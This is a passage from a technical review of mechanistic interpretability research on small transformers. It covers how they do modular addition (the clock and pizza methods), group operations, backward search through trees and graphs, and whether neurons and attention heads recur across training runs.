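The first two methods change the model, so a circuit they find may not be the one the original model used. Senthil Kumar checked this on the task about Mary and John. The condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of them with roles documented in earlier work, while a comparable circuit from the unaltered model needed 61. Senthil Kumar describes the smaller circuit as a sufficient part of the known mechanism, not a reconstruction of it. Yan and colleagues' method stays closer to the original weights but is still an approximation.

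Neither Senthil Kumar nor Yan and colleagues included a bracket task. Applying their methods to the dense models that fail on long lists could show whether those models also judge depth by averaging over the text.

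## Adding numbers by rotation around a circle

Researchers train some of the most closely studied small transformers only on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. A 12-hour clock has a modulus of 12, so 8 + 6 = 2.

A programmer would add the numbers and subtract the modulus if the total reaches or exceeds it. The model can't start by adding, because it receives each number as a token, and nothing in the input shows that 6 comes after 5. The obvious alternative is to memorise the answers.

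Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call it grokking when a model starts to answer new examples correctly long after it has learned its training examples. By then, this model was placing the numbers around circles and adding them by rotation.

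### The clock method

Here is how the method works for 8 + 6 with a modulus of 12:

1. The embedding places each number $n$ on a circle at the angle $wn$, where $w$ is 30 degrees, and stores the point's coordinates, $\cos(wn)$ and $\sin(wn)$. The number 8 is at 240 degrees, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180 degrees, or (−1, 0).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these coordinates into those of the sum, using the identities

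$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

   The result is (0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 60 degrees.
3. The output matrices compare this point with the position of every possible answer $c$, which gives the logit

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

The logit is highest, at 1, when $c$ is 2. Moving 14 steps around a circle of 12 ends at the same place as moving 2 steps, so the model doesn't calculate the remainder separately.

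With only one circle, the right answer's logit is only slightly higher than its neighbours'. The neighbouring answers 1 and 3 get logits of 0.87, and with a modulus of 113 the neighbours would get 0.998. The model therefore uses several circles with different spacing. On a circle with frequency $k$, consecutive numbers are $k$ steps apart, so the angle between them is $w_k = 2\pi k/P$, where $P$ is the modulus. The table adds a circle of frequency 5 to the clock example.

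| Distance of $c$ from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Frequency 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Every circle gives the right answer its highest score, but most wrong answers get different scores from different circles. Adding the second circle increases the right answer's lead from 0.13 to 1.

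### Replacing parts of the model with the formula

Nanda and colleagues noticed that values throughout the network rose and fell periodically as the input numbers changed. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that the embedding used only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the model relied on five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variation in the logits.

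They then replaced or removed parts of the model and measured its loss.

| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the weighted sum of five cosines | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions of MLP output that match the five frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

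Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73, so the model can do nothing useful without the ten directions. The improvements in the third and fourth rows suggest that the formula leaves out mostly noise, though they have no practical effect because a loss of 10⁻⁷ is already so close to zero.

Nanda and colleagues also used the formula to follow the model through training. They measured how well the model did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training pairs when they removed those frequencies. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the model memorised answers. The rotation method then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, but the model's answers to unseen pairs stayed poor and showed no sign of it. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

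Circles also conflict with neural collapse, a general theory of trained classifiers. The theory predicts that a network's internal vectors for $P$ possible answers will spread over $P-1$ dimensions, but a circle needs only two (*Beyond Neural Collapse*, 2026). Related mechanisms may exist in language models too. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes evidence that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours.

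### The pizza method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change to the architecture leads to a different method. They compared two one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 59, an ordinary one and one whose attention weights were fixed and equal. Both models placed numbers on circles, but the second averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

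For 8 + 6, the average of the points for 8 (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 (−1, 0) is (−0.75, −0.43). This point is inside the circle at 210 degrees, halfway between 180 and 240. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the position of 2.

The doubling is necessary because pairs of numbers with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 + 1 and 7 + 7 both equal 2 modulo 12, but their midpoints are at 30 and 210 degrees. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza method.

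The midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart, and this weakens the signal. The logit becomes

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The clock method has no such factor. All four sums below equal 2 modulo 12, but the pizza method gives the right answer a different logit for each.

| Sum | Difference between the numbers | Clock logit for 2 | Pizza logit for 2 |
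|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle, and so are 9 and 3, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. But 10 + 4 and 9 + 3 have different answers. A pizza model with only this circle can't distinguish the two sums, but a clock model can.

With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in each model's embedding, the fixed-attention model's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, while the ordinary model's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The fixed-attention model got 32.8 per cent of all pairs right with one circle, 91.4 per cent with three and 100 per cent with all six. Additional circles evidently help because a pair that is nearly opposite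 on one circle may be close together on another.

They also defined a score for sorting networks automatically, called distance irrelevance:

$$q = \frac{\text{average spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same } a-b}{\text{spread of the correct logits among all pairs}},$$

where spread means standard deviation. In a pure pizza network, the difference $a-b$ fixes the correct logit, so $q$ is close to zero. The fixed-attention model scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

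### When networks switch methods

The clock method has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Attention can do this, because it multiplies a weight that depends on one token by a value from another. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily provide. (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so $|x|$ is the sum of the outputs for $x$ and $-x$.)

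Zhong and colleagues tested this explanation by mixing fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the networks' scores changed sharply from pizza-like to clock-like. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less. Networks near the boundary might use the clock method on some circles and the pizza method on others.

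Many networks used neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers met the researchers' strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and how these networks add remains unexplained. *Beyond Neural Collapse* therefore overstates how consistently the circle appears when it calls it a robust regularity across studies.

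### How neurons double an angle

These studies showed that the MLP's output matched the formulas, but not how its neurons produced that output. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this for models with fixed attention.

Let $\theta = w(a+b)/2$ be the angle of the midpoint. Leaving aside the factor for its distance from the centre, a neuron with phase $\phi$ computes $\text{ReLU}[\cos(\theta+\phi)]$. It then adds this value to the logit of each answer $c$, multiplied by $\cos(wc+2\phi)$. The phase in the output is twice the phase in the input. If many neurons have evenly spaced phases, their sum approximates an integral:

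$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}[\cos(\theta+\phi)]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \frac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The right-hand side is the logit the model must compute. This works because ReLU cuts off the negative half of the wave, leaving a shape that contains a component that repeats twice as fast. The doubled output phases make this component add up across neurons while the others cancel. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve.

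In the main model that Yip and colleagues studied, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by 3 to 5 per cent. They trained 150 more models with different random seeds. In 100 of the 151, each neuron's main frequency was the same in its input and output. Among these 100 models, the error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the circles. The researchers also calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the error from the weights alone, but for the main model it was 48 to 70 per cent. They don't fully understand why the actual error is so much smaller.

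### Pizza models with clock-like outputs

Yip and colleagues then found that the clock formula fit their main model's outputs better than the pizza formula did, explaining 98 per cent of the variation in the logits compared with 86 per cent. But this model's attention was fixed, so it could not use attention to multiply the two inputs.

The explanation is that most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. This adds a term proportional to

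$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

which supports the right answer most strongly when the two numbers are opposite, where the pizza signal disappears. Suppose this term has a weight of one half in the clock example. The pizza logits of 1, 0.87, 0.5 and 0 then become 0.5, 0.62, 0.75 and 0.5. The weak spot has gone, and the logit depends much less on the difference between the numbers.

A network's outputs are therefore not enough to identify its method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports distance irrelevance scores of 0.976 to 0.990 for its modular-addition networks, far above the 0.6 that Zhong and colleagues used as the boundary between pizza and clock. These scores show that the logits hardly depend on the difference between the inputs, but a pizza network with a good enough correction could also score highly. The same study found that the basis for either method explained 81 per cent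 of the variation in artificial data generated by the other, so a fairly good fit to one formula doesn't rule out the other method.

### Representations or cosets?

A similar dispute arose over a more general task. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Combining two reorderings gives another reordering, and the result can depend on which one is applied first.

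Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer, mostly without attention, to combine elements of such groups. They proposed that the networks use representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying matrices. The score for an answer $c$ is then the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

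$$\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1}),$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the operation that undoes $c$. The trace is largest when $c$ is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the clock method is a special case.

In a network trained on $S_5$, scores from two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the logits. Replacing the logits with these scores lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues had the same kind of evidence for the clock, and it has the same weakness in both cases, because it tests the outputs more directly than the steps that produce them.

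*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) analysed the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it doesn't multiply matrices. The paper found that almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, depending on each reordering's coset. A coset here is a set such as "all reorderings that put object 1 in fifth place".

The simplest neurons use whether a reordering is even or odd, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. One such neuron adds 1 if the left input is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd, and does the reverse for the right input. The total is 2 when the left input is even and the right is odd, and zero or negative otherwise, so after ReLU the neuron is active only in the first case, which makes the combined reordering odd. A neuron with the signs reversed detects the other case that gives an odd result.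 Larger sets of neurons compute whether the result puts a given object in a given place. The 25 combinations of object and place together identify the answer.

Stander and colleagues remarked that it is hard to be confident in an interpretation even for a task this simple and well understood. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the two earlier accounts each described part of the mechanism. The network learns a small set of vectors, which the matrices of a representation rearrange among themselves. In one representation of $S_5$, for example, there are five evenly spaced vectors. A neuron's weights therefore follow the representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found, but take only a few values, as Stander and colleagues found.

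Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. For 45 per cent of their $S_5$ models, they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy, three times faster than by checking all inputs. They couldn't prove any useful minimum with only the earlier explanations. This is strong evidence that the combined explanation captures something both earlier ones missed, at least for those models.

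### Are the clock and the pizza the same algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza methods are two versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one do modular addition in smaller pieces if the modulus has suitable factors. For example, 12 is 3 times 4, so one can work out 8 + 6 modulo 12 from the sum's remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. Both remainders are 2, and the only number from 0 to 11 that fits both is 2.

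Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, here a set of equally spaced numbers such as 2, 5, 8 and 11. But 59 and 113 are prime, so this method can't work exactly for them. McCracken and colleagues propose that each neuron instead picks out an approximate coset, a group of numbers close together on that neuron's circle. Each circle leaves several candidates, and the right answer is the one that scores well on every circle.

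This account predicts how many circles a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that if the frequencies are random, the right answer leads every other answer by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that the number of frequencies $m$ satisfies

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For a modulus of 113, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, six frequencies are enough, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. For a modulus 100 times larger, nine are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. When the modulus was 66, which does have factors, networks favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets.

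These results support the account, but they don't show that the clock and pizza methods are the same. McCracken and colleagues describe their method as an abstract algorithm that different networks can carry out in different ways, just as long division can be done on paper or by a computer chip. The account explains why a handful of circles is enough, but it doesn't predict whether a network with one circle will fail on opposite numbers, which is where the clock and pizza methods differ.

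*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) challenges the distinction between clock and pizza models by examining their neurons. In the clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency, plotted for every pair of numbers, filled a disc, as in the pizza model. A pure clock would have placed them on the edge of a circle. When the researchers trained 703 networks of each type, most neurons in those with either fixed or ordinary attention responded most strongly to pairs of equal or nearly equal numbers, as expected if both types of network average the points representing the two numbers. The researchers conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur in practice.

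This is good evidence that the ordinary transformers rely heavily on averaging. But other results in the same paper show that the two types differ. Some neurons in the ordinary transformers also contained a component that depends on the sum $a+b$, and computing that component requires multiplication. One of the tests devised by Zhong and colleagues compares how the logits respond to small changes in each input. It separated the two types fairly well on average, although some individual networks overlapped.

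The experiment with a single circle is also hard to explain if both types of model only average the two points. Removing the other circles removes the second frequency that pizza models need for pairs of opposite points, yet the ordinary model's accuracy still didn't depend on the difference between its inputs. Most likely, ordinary transformers average the two points as pizza models do and also use attention to do some multiplication. If so, the clock and the pizza are better seen as two ends of a range than as two separate algorithms, and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem describes the whole range in less detail.

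### Two results suggested by a small model

In all of these studies, the researchers already knew how to solve the task and had to find out how the network did it. In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead used a transformer's attention patterns to find mathematical statements that they then proved.

Researchers studied the symmetries of a plane tiled with equilateral triangles, which form an infinite group called $\widetilde{A}_2$. Every symmetry is a combination of three reflections, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, so one can write it as a "word" in these letters. Different words can describe the same symmetry, as $a_1a_2a_1$ and $a_2a_1a_2$ do. The researchers trained a transformer with one attention layer to predict which letters can come first, or which can come last, in a shortest word for a given symmetry. Each training word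 was in a standard form, the alphabetically first of the shortest words for its symmetry.

For the question about last letters, the attention from the final letter followed an alternating pattern that distinguished odd from even positions. This led Grigsby and colleagues to the following result. Take a shortest word $s_1 \dots s_n$ with at least two letters. Its last letter can obviously come last. The only other letter that might is the second-to-last one, and it can do so exactly when

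$$s_i = s_{i+2} \quad \text{for some } i \text{ that is odd or even like } n.$$

In $a_1a_2a_1$, the first and third letters match and both 1 and 3 are odd, so $a_2$ can also come last, as it does in $a_2a_1a_2$. Adding $a_3$ to the end gives a word of length 4. The only match still starts at position 1, and 1 is odd while 4 is even, so only $a_3$ can come last.

For the question about first letters, the model concentrated its attention on the beginning of the word. The researchers proved that the first six letters of the standard form determine the answer, however long the word is. The model remained accurate when they hid everything after the fifth letter.

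Grigsby and colleagues did not trace the circuit that produces the answers, but the proofs of the two results don't depend on the model. They think that experts probably know both results already, though they found no explicit reference to either. The model was also highly accurate on words it hadn't seen. In one test, 16.3 per cent of the cases were new to it, and it answered all of those correctly.

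## Searching a tree backward from the goal

Modular addition takes the same few steps whichever numbers the model receives. Finding a path through a graph can take any number of steps, but a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to do them in before it outputs a token.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studied a model that finds paths through trees. Each tree in the study is a set of nodes connected by edges, which are arrows from parents to children. Every node except the root has exactly one parent, and no node has more than two children. A node without children is a leaf. The prompt lists all the edges, then the goal, which is a leaf, and finally the root. The model must output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time.

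The model has six layers with one attention head each, a 128-dimensional residual stream and 1.2 million parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes, with the edges in shuffled order. It got the whole path right on 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. Memorisation can't explain this accuracy, because the model had seen only a tiny fraction of the possible trees.

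The model outputs the path from the root to the goal, but it finds that path by searching backward from the goal. Each node has only one parent, so a backward search involves no choices. A forward search would look up the root's children, then their children, and so on until it found the goal, exploring both branches at every fork. Programmers have long used the backward method, called backward chaining, so the direction of the search is only mildly surprising. It is much harder to guess how the model handles paths with more steps than it has layers.

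### One level per layer

A seven-node tree might have root A, goal G and the edges A→B, A→C, C→D, D→E, E→F and F→G. The only fork is at A, where B is a dead end.

The head in the first layer copies the start of each edge onto the token for its end, so the token for G in "F→G" also holds F. The same head copies the goal onto the last token of the prompt. In each later layer, the head at that last token finds the edge that ends at the most recently reached node and copies the start of that edge. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. They are induction heads in reverse, since they copy what came before a match instead of what came after it.

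| Layer | What the head does at the last token | Partial path at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the goal | G |
| 2 | Finds F→G | F, G |
| 3 | Finds E→F | E, F, G |
| 4 | Finds D→E | D, E, F, G |
| 5 | Finds C→D | C, D, E, F, G |
| 6 | Finds A→C | A, C, D, E, F, G |

The path now reaches A, so the next node must be C. After the model outputs C, it repeats the search from G at the new last token. If the goal is closer, the climb stops early. Because the first layer only prepares the edges, a model with $L$ layers can climb at most $L-1$ edges this way, or five in this case.

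Probes support the first step. After the first layer, a probe could read both ends of an edge from the token for its end with an F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before it. (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

The account also predicts that the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node $\ell-1$ edges above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this more strictly with causal scrubbing, the test that the sparse models' circuits did not fully pass. They took two trees that had the same node at that height above the goal but differed elsewhere, and replaced the head's output on one tree with its output on the other. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100 per cent of its performance, which is strong causal evidence that it climbs the tree from the goal.

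On longer paths, swapping the outputs of the first four heads still did little harm, but swapping those of the last two made the model confidently wrong. The last two heads must therefore do something else when the goal is far away.

### Partial paths stored on commas

On long paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time, using tokens that it doesn't need for anything else. Some are commas, and others are the tokens for the starts of edges, which are redundant once the first layer has copied their content. Brinkmann and colleagues call them register tokens. They hold the intermediate results of the search, unlike the commas in Pythia-2.8b, which summarise the text before them.

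Suppose the model had only five layers. The last token could then climb only four edges, from G to C, and would not reach A. But suppose a comma late in the edge list also climbs the tree, starting from D. It reaches C in layer 2 and A in layer 3, so it holds the path A, C, D. By layer 4, the last token holds the path D, E, F, G. Both paths include D, so in layer 5 the last token can attend to the comma and copy C and A from it.

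The comma's starting node, D, can't depend on the goal, because the goal comes after the edge list and information moves only forward. The starting node depends mostly on the comma's position. Across 1,000 trees, each register token tended to start from the same node whatever the tree looked like. For example, the token at position 36 usually started from node 6, but it started from a different node if node 6 was a leaf or had not yet appeared in the list.

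The model thus works out several partial paths from fairly arbitrary starting points and uses whichever ones connect to the goal. A programmer would avoid this because most of the work is wasted, but it takes a transformer no extra computation, because a transformer runs every layer at every token anyway.

To check that register tokens hold partial paths, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a probe on the residual stream after layer 4. The probe scored 0.93, but they had inferred the expected paths from attention patterns, so this mainly confirms that they read those patterns correctly. They got causal evidence from patching, replacing the register tokens' residual stream values after layer 4 with values from another tree. The model's preference for the right node didn't change on paths of up to four edges and barely changed at five. On longer paths it fell substantially, as the account predicts.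 The preference didn't depend entirely on the register tokens, so something else also contributed.

### A guess that ignores the goal

Brinkmann and colleagues traced the extra help to a simple rule in the last two layers, which favours children of the current node that have children themselves. The heads attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. For each edge they attend to, they lower the logit of the node at its end and raise the logit of the node at its start.

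In the seven-node tree, the current node is A, so the heads ignore A→B and A→C. If every edge has an effect of the same size, C gains 1 from C→D. D, E and F each gain 1 and lose 1, G loses 1, and B stays at 0, so C has the highest score without any search.

This rule can't help when both children have children of their own. But it works well on long paths, because a long path uses most of the 16 nodes and leaves few for side branches, so many of those branches are single leaves.

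The evidence for this rule is weaker than for the rest of the account. Probes for the current node's children scored 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6, and the heads' weights fit the description. Neither result comes from an intervention, so it is unclear how often the model depends on the rule.

### Where the search should fail

By layer 4, each token has climbed at most three edges. If layers 5 and 6 can each add one partial path of that length, the search can cover at most nine edges. If the path to the goal is longer, or if no register token started from a useful node, the model would have to guess.

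Brinkmann and colleagues did not observe this failure directly, because they report accuracy for all trees together rather than by path length. Their overall accuracy of 99.7 per cent does not rule out frequent failures on long paths, since guessing works best on those paths. The longest possible path, with 15 edges, uses all 16 nodes and has no forks. Testing the model on larger trees, with long paths and equally long side branches, would distinguish searching from guessing.

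The order of the edges could also matter, since a register token can use only edges that come before it. The detailed analysis covers only edge lists that run from the leaves up to the root. Brinkmann and colleagues say their preliminary observations of other orders suggest that the model uses similar mechanisms but different register tokens.

*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) reports that a three-layer transformer that had to follow a chain of facts for a fixed number of steps had perfect accuracy for three steps, 46.1 per cent for four and 25.1 per cent for five. The paper's theory had predicted that four steps would work only when the facts came in certain orders, and that five would fail. A model that used its first layer for preparation and then moved one step per layer would have managed only two steps, so this model must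 do more than that.

### Doubling the reach with each layer

A model can search further by merging partial paths throughout the network. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found this in six-layer models that search more general graphs, in which a node can have several parents. Each node's token stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges this set with one stored at another token. If A's set includes D and D's set includes G, a single merge adds G to A's set. The search distance can therefore double with each layer, from one step to two, four and eight. The register tokens in the tree model are a limited version of this, because the model merges their paths only near the end.

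A six-layer model trained on a balanced mix of easy and hard searches solved nearly all new graphs of up to 41 nodes, including searches up to 20 steps deep. To see how, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights on 2,000 inputs to find the ones that mattered. For almost all inputs, those weights formed an unbroken chain of merges along the path in the trained models, but not in an untrained one.

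Many of the merges combined smaller sets than they could have, so the reach did not always double. This may be why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also complete searches of 13 and 14 steps, but no longer ones. Unlike GPT-style models, these models let every token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which makes merging easier.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with $k \ge 3$ layers can look ahead

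$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps, which is 3 steps with four layers and 129 with ten. Their proof constructs suitable weights but doesn't show that training would find them. They proved that training succeeds only for two-layer models that write out each step of the search.

### What training finds

Small transformers often fail on searches that need far fewer layers than they have. When Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on larger and larger graphs, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero, and making the models bigger didn't help.

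*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested an eight-layer model with 1.6 million parameters on star graphs. In a star graph, several branches of equal length leave a central node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model has to name the first node on that branch. Nothing near the centre shows which branch is correct, so the model has to trace the edges back from the goal, as *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) explains.

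The model learned the task when branches were three nodes long but not when they were four, although eight layers are more than enough to climb four edges. Adding layers made no difference. When the model succeeded with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the path between the goal and the centre, which suggests a backward search. With two branches it did not, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may instead follow one branch forward and choose the other if the first doesn't lead to the goal.

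One likely reason Brinkmann and colleagues' model learned to search so much further than Xu and colleagues' models is that its training included searches of many lengths. Even within a single example, the search gets shorter as the path approaches the goal, and many later steps also involve a fork. Xu and colleagues trained each model on one branch length and scored only the first node, so the models had no easier cases to build on.

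Training on the whole path doesn't solve this problem for star graphs. During training, the model sees the correct path so far, so it can predict every node after the first by following a single edge from the previous one. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that models learn this forward shortcut, so only the first node trains them to search backward. Hiding parts of the path during training made the task learnable, partly because predicting the next node then required shorter backward searches.

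Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, saw the same contrast between stars and trees. On star graphs with two branches, accuracy under ordinary training never rose above chance, 50 per cent. On binary trees, where forks make the shortcut useless, accuracy improved with more data. Training the model to predict two tokens ahead instead of one raised accuracy on the star graphs to 100 per cent. In a simplified two-layer version, the first layer attended to the goal and the second found the edge that ended there, as the first two layers of the tree model do.

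Much larger models also struggle to learn long searches when they can't write out the steps. After further training on star graphs, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to search five steps but not six. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could show examples but not train further, reached seven. But models that learned to write out the backward path solved 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates. Each token they write gives them another pass through all the layers, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the search. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees by writing the path from the goal to the root and then reversing it. But Saparov and colleagues' small models still had trouble with larger graphs when they wrote out a forward search that backtracked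 from dead ends.

*Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer trained on shortest paths that relies on distances between its learned embeddings of the edges. The paper contrasts this method with the layer-by-layer climb from the goal that Brinkmann and colleagues found.

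## Whether the same strategies recur in other training runs and larger models

The tree-search findings come from one trained network, and many of the other cases also come from just one or a few. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training, points out that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually don't know whether GPT-2 Medium has it too, or whether GPT-2 small would develop it again from different random starting weights.

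Retraining a network from a new random seed changes little except the starting weights. Moving from GPT-2 to Pythia also changes the architecture and the training text, and moving to a larger model adds layers and components. A strategy could therefore recur after one of these changes but not another.

The answer also depends on what counts as the same strategy. In their study of GPT-2 neurons, Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which models can agree, illustrated here with modular addition:

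| Level | What two models have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Their answers | Both add correctly |
| Algorithmic | The steps they take | Both average two points on a circle |
| Representational | The information they hold | Both place numbers on circles |
| Implementation | Components with the same job | Each has a neuron that responds to the same pairs of numbers |

### Neurons and heads after retraining

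Gurnee and colleagues compared individual neurons across five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activity correlated with it most closely. The best match among 98,304 candidates will correlate somewhat by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

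Only 1.23 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium were universal, compared with 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, to be active rarely and to respond to something recognisable. For example, one is active just after a comma and another in medical text. The researchers also found neurons that control how much an attention head attends to the first token, which effectively turns the head on or off.

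These percentages probably understate how much the copies have in common. If one copy represents medical text with a single neuron and another spreads the same information over three, the method may find no match. The threshold of 0.5 is also arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through training and found that in the last two layers, more than 90 per cent of them stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next. It also reports that zeroing all the other neurons barely changed the models' predictions. If universal neurons are as rare as the earlier study found, this would mean that nearly all MLP neurons are dispensable, which is hard to believe.

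Attention heads match across training runs better than neurons do, at least by where they attend. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small architectures. They compared each head's attention pattern with that of the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable in deeper models. Adding weight decay made heads in the deeper models considerably more alike across copies and barely changed how well the models predicted text.

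These similarities may overstate how alike the heads are. Two heads that both give nearly all their attention to the first token will match closely, even if they do different things on the few occasions when they attend elsewhere. Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads, but they measured its similarity differently, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

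The attention heads that perform a task can change even within a single training run. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". They followed ten training runs of Pythia-410M and one of Pythia-1B. All eleven models learned the task within the first 2 per cent of training, but none had the same three leading heads at that point as at the end of training. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information early on, and a head in layer 13 later became the main route. Accuracy barely changed, so the model's answers would not have revealed the switch.

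### Three circuits for one task

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, compared whole circuits. The task, called retrieval, extends the induction task to several steps. For example, given "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", the model has to go from c to b, from b to a and from a to 3. Muşat trained three transformers, each with 12 layers and one head per layer, on a version that used random vectors instead of words and had three steps per chain.

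All three models learned the task, and in each the first useful head connected the two members of every pair. The first layer of the tree-search model does the same for the two ends of an edge. The rest of the circuit differed greatly between the three models. Each used four heads, although three are enough. In one model, a single head could have replaced the heads in layers 7 and 11.

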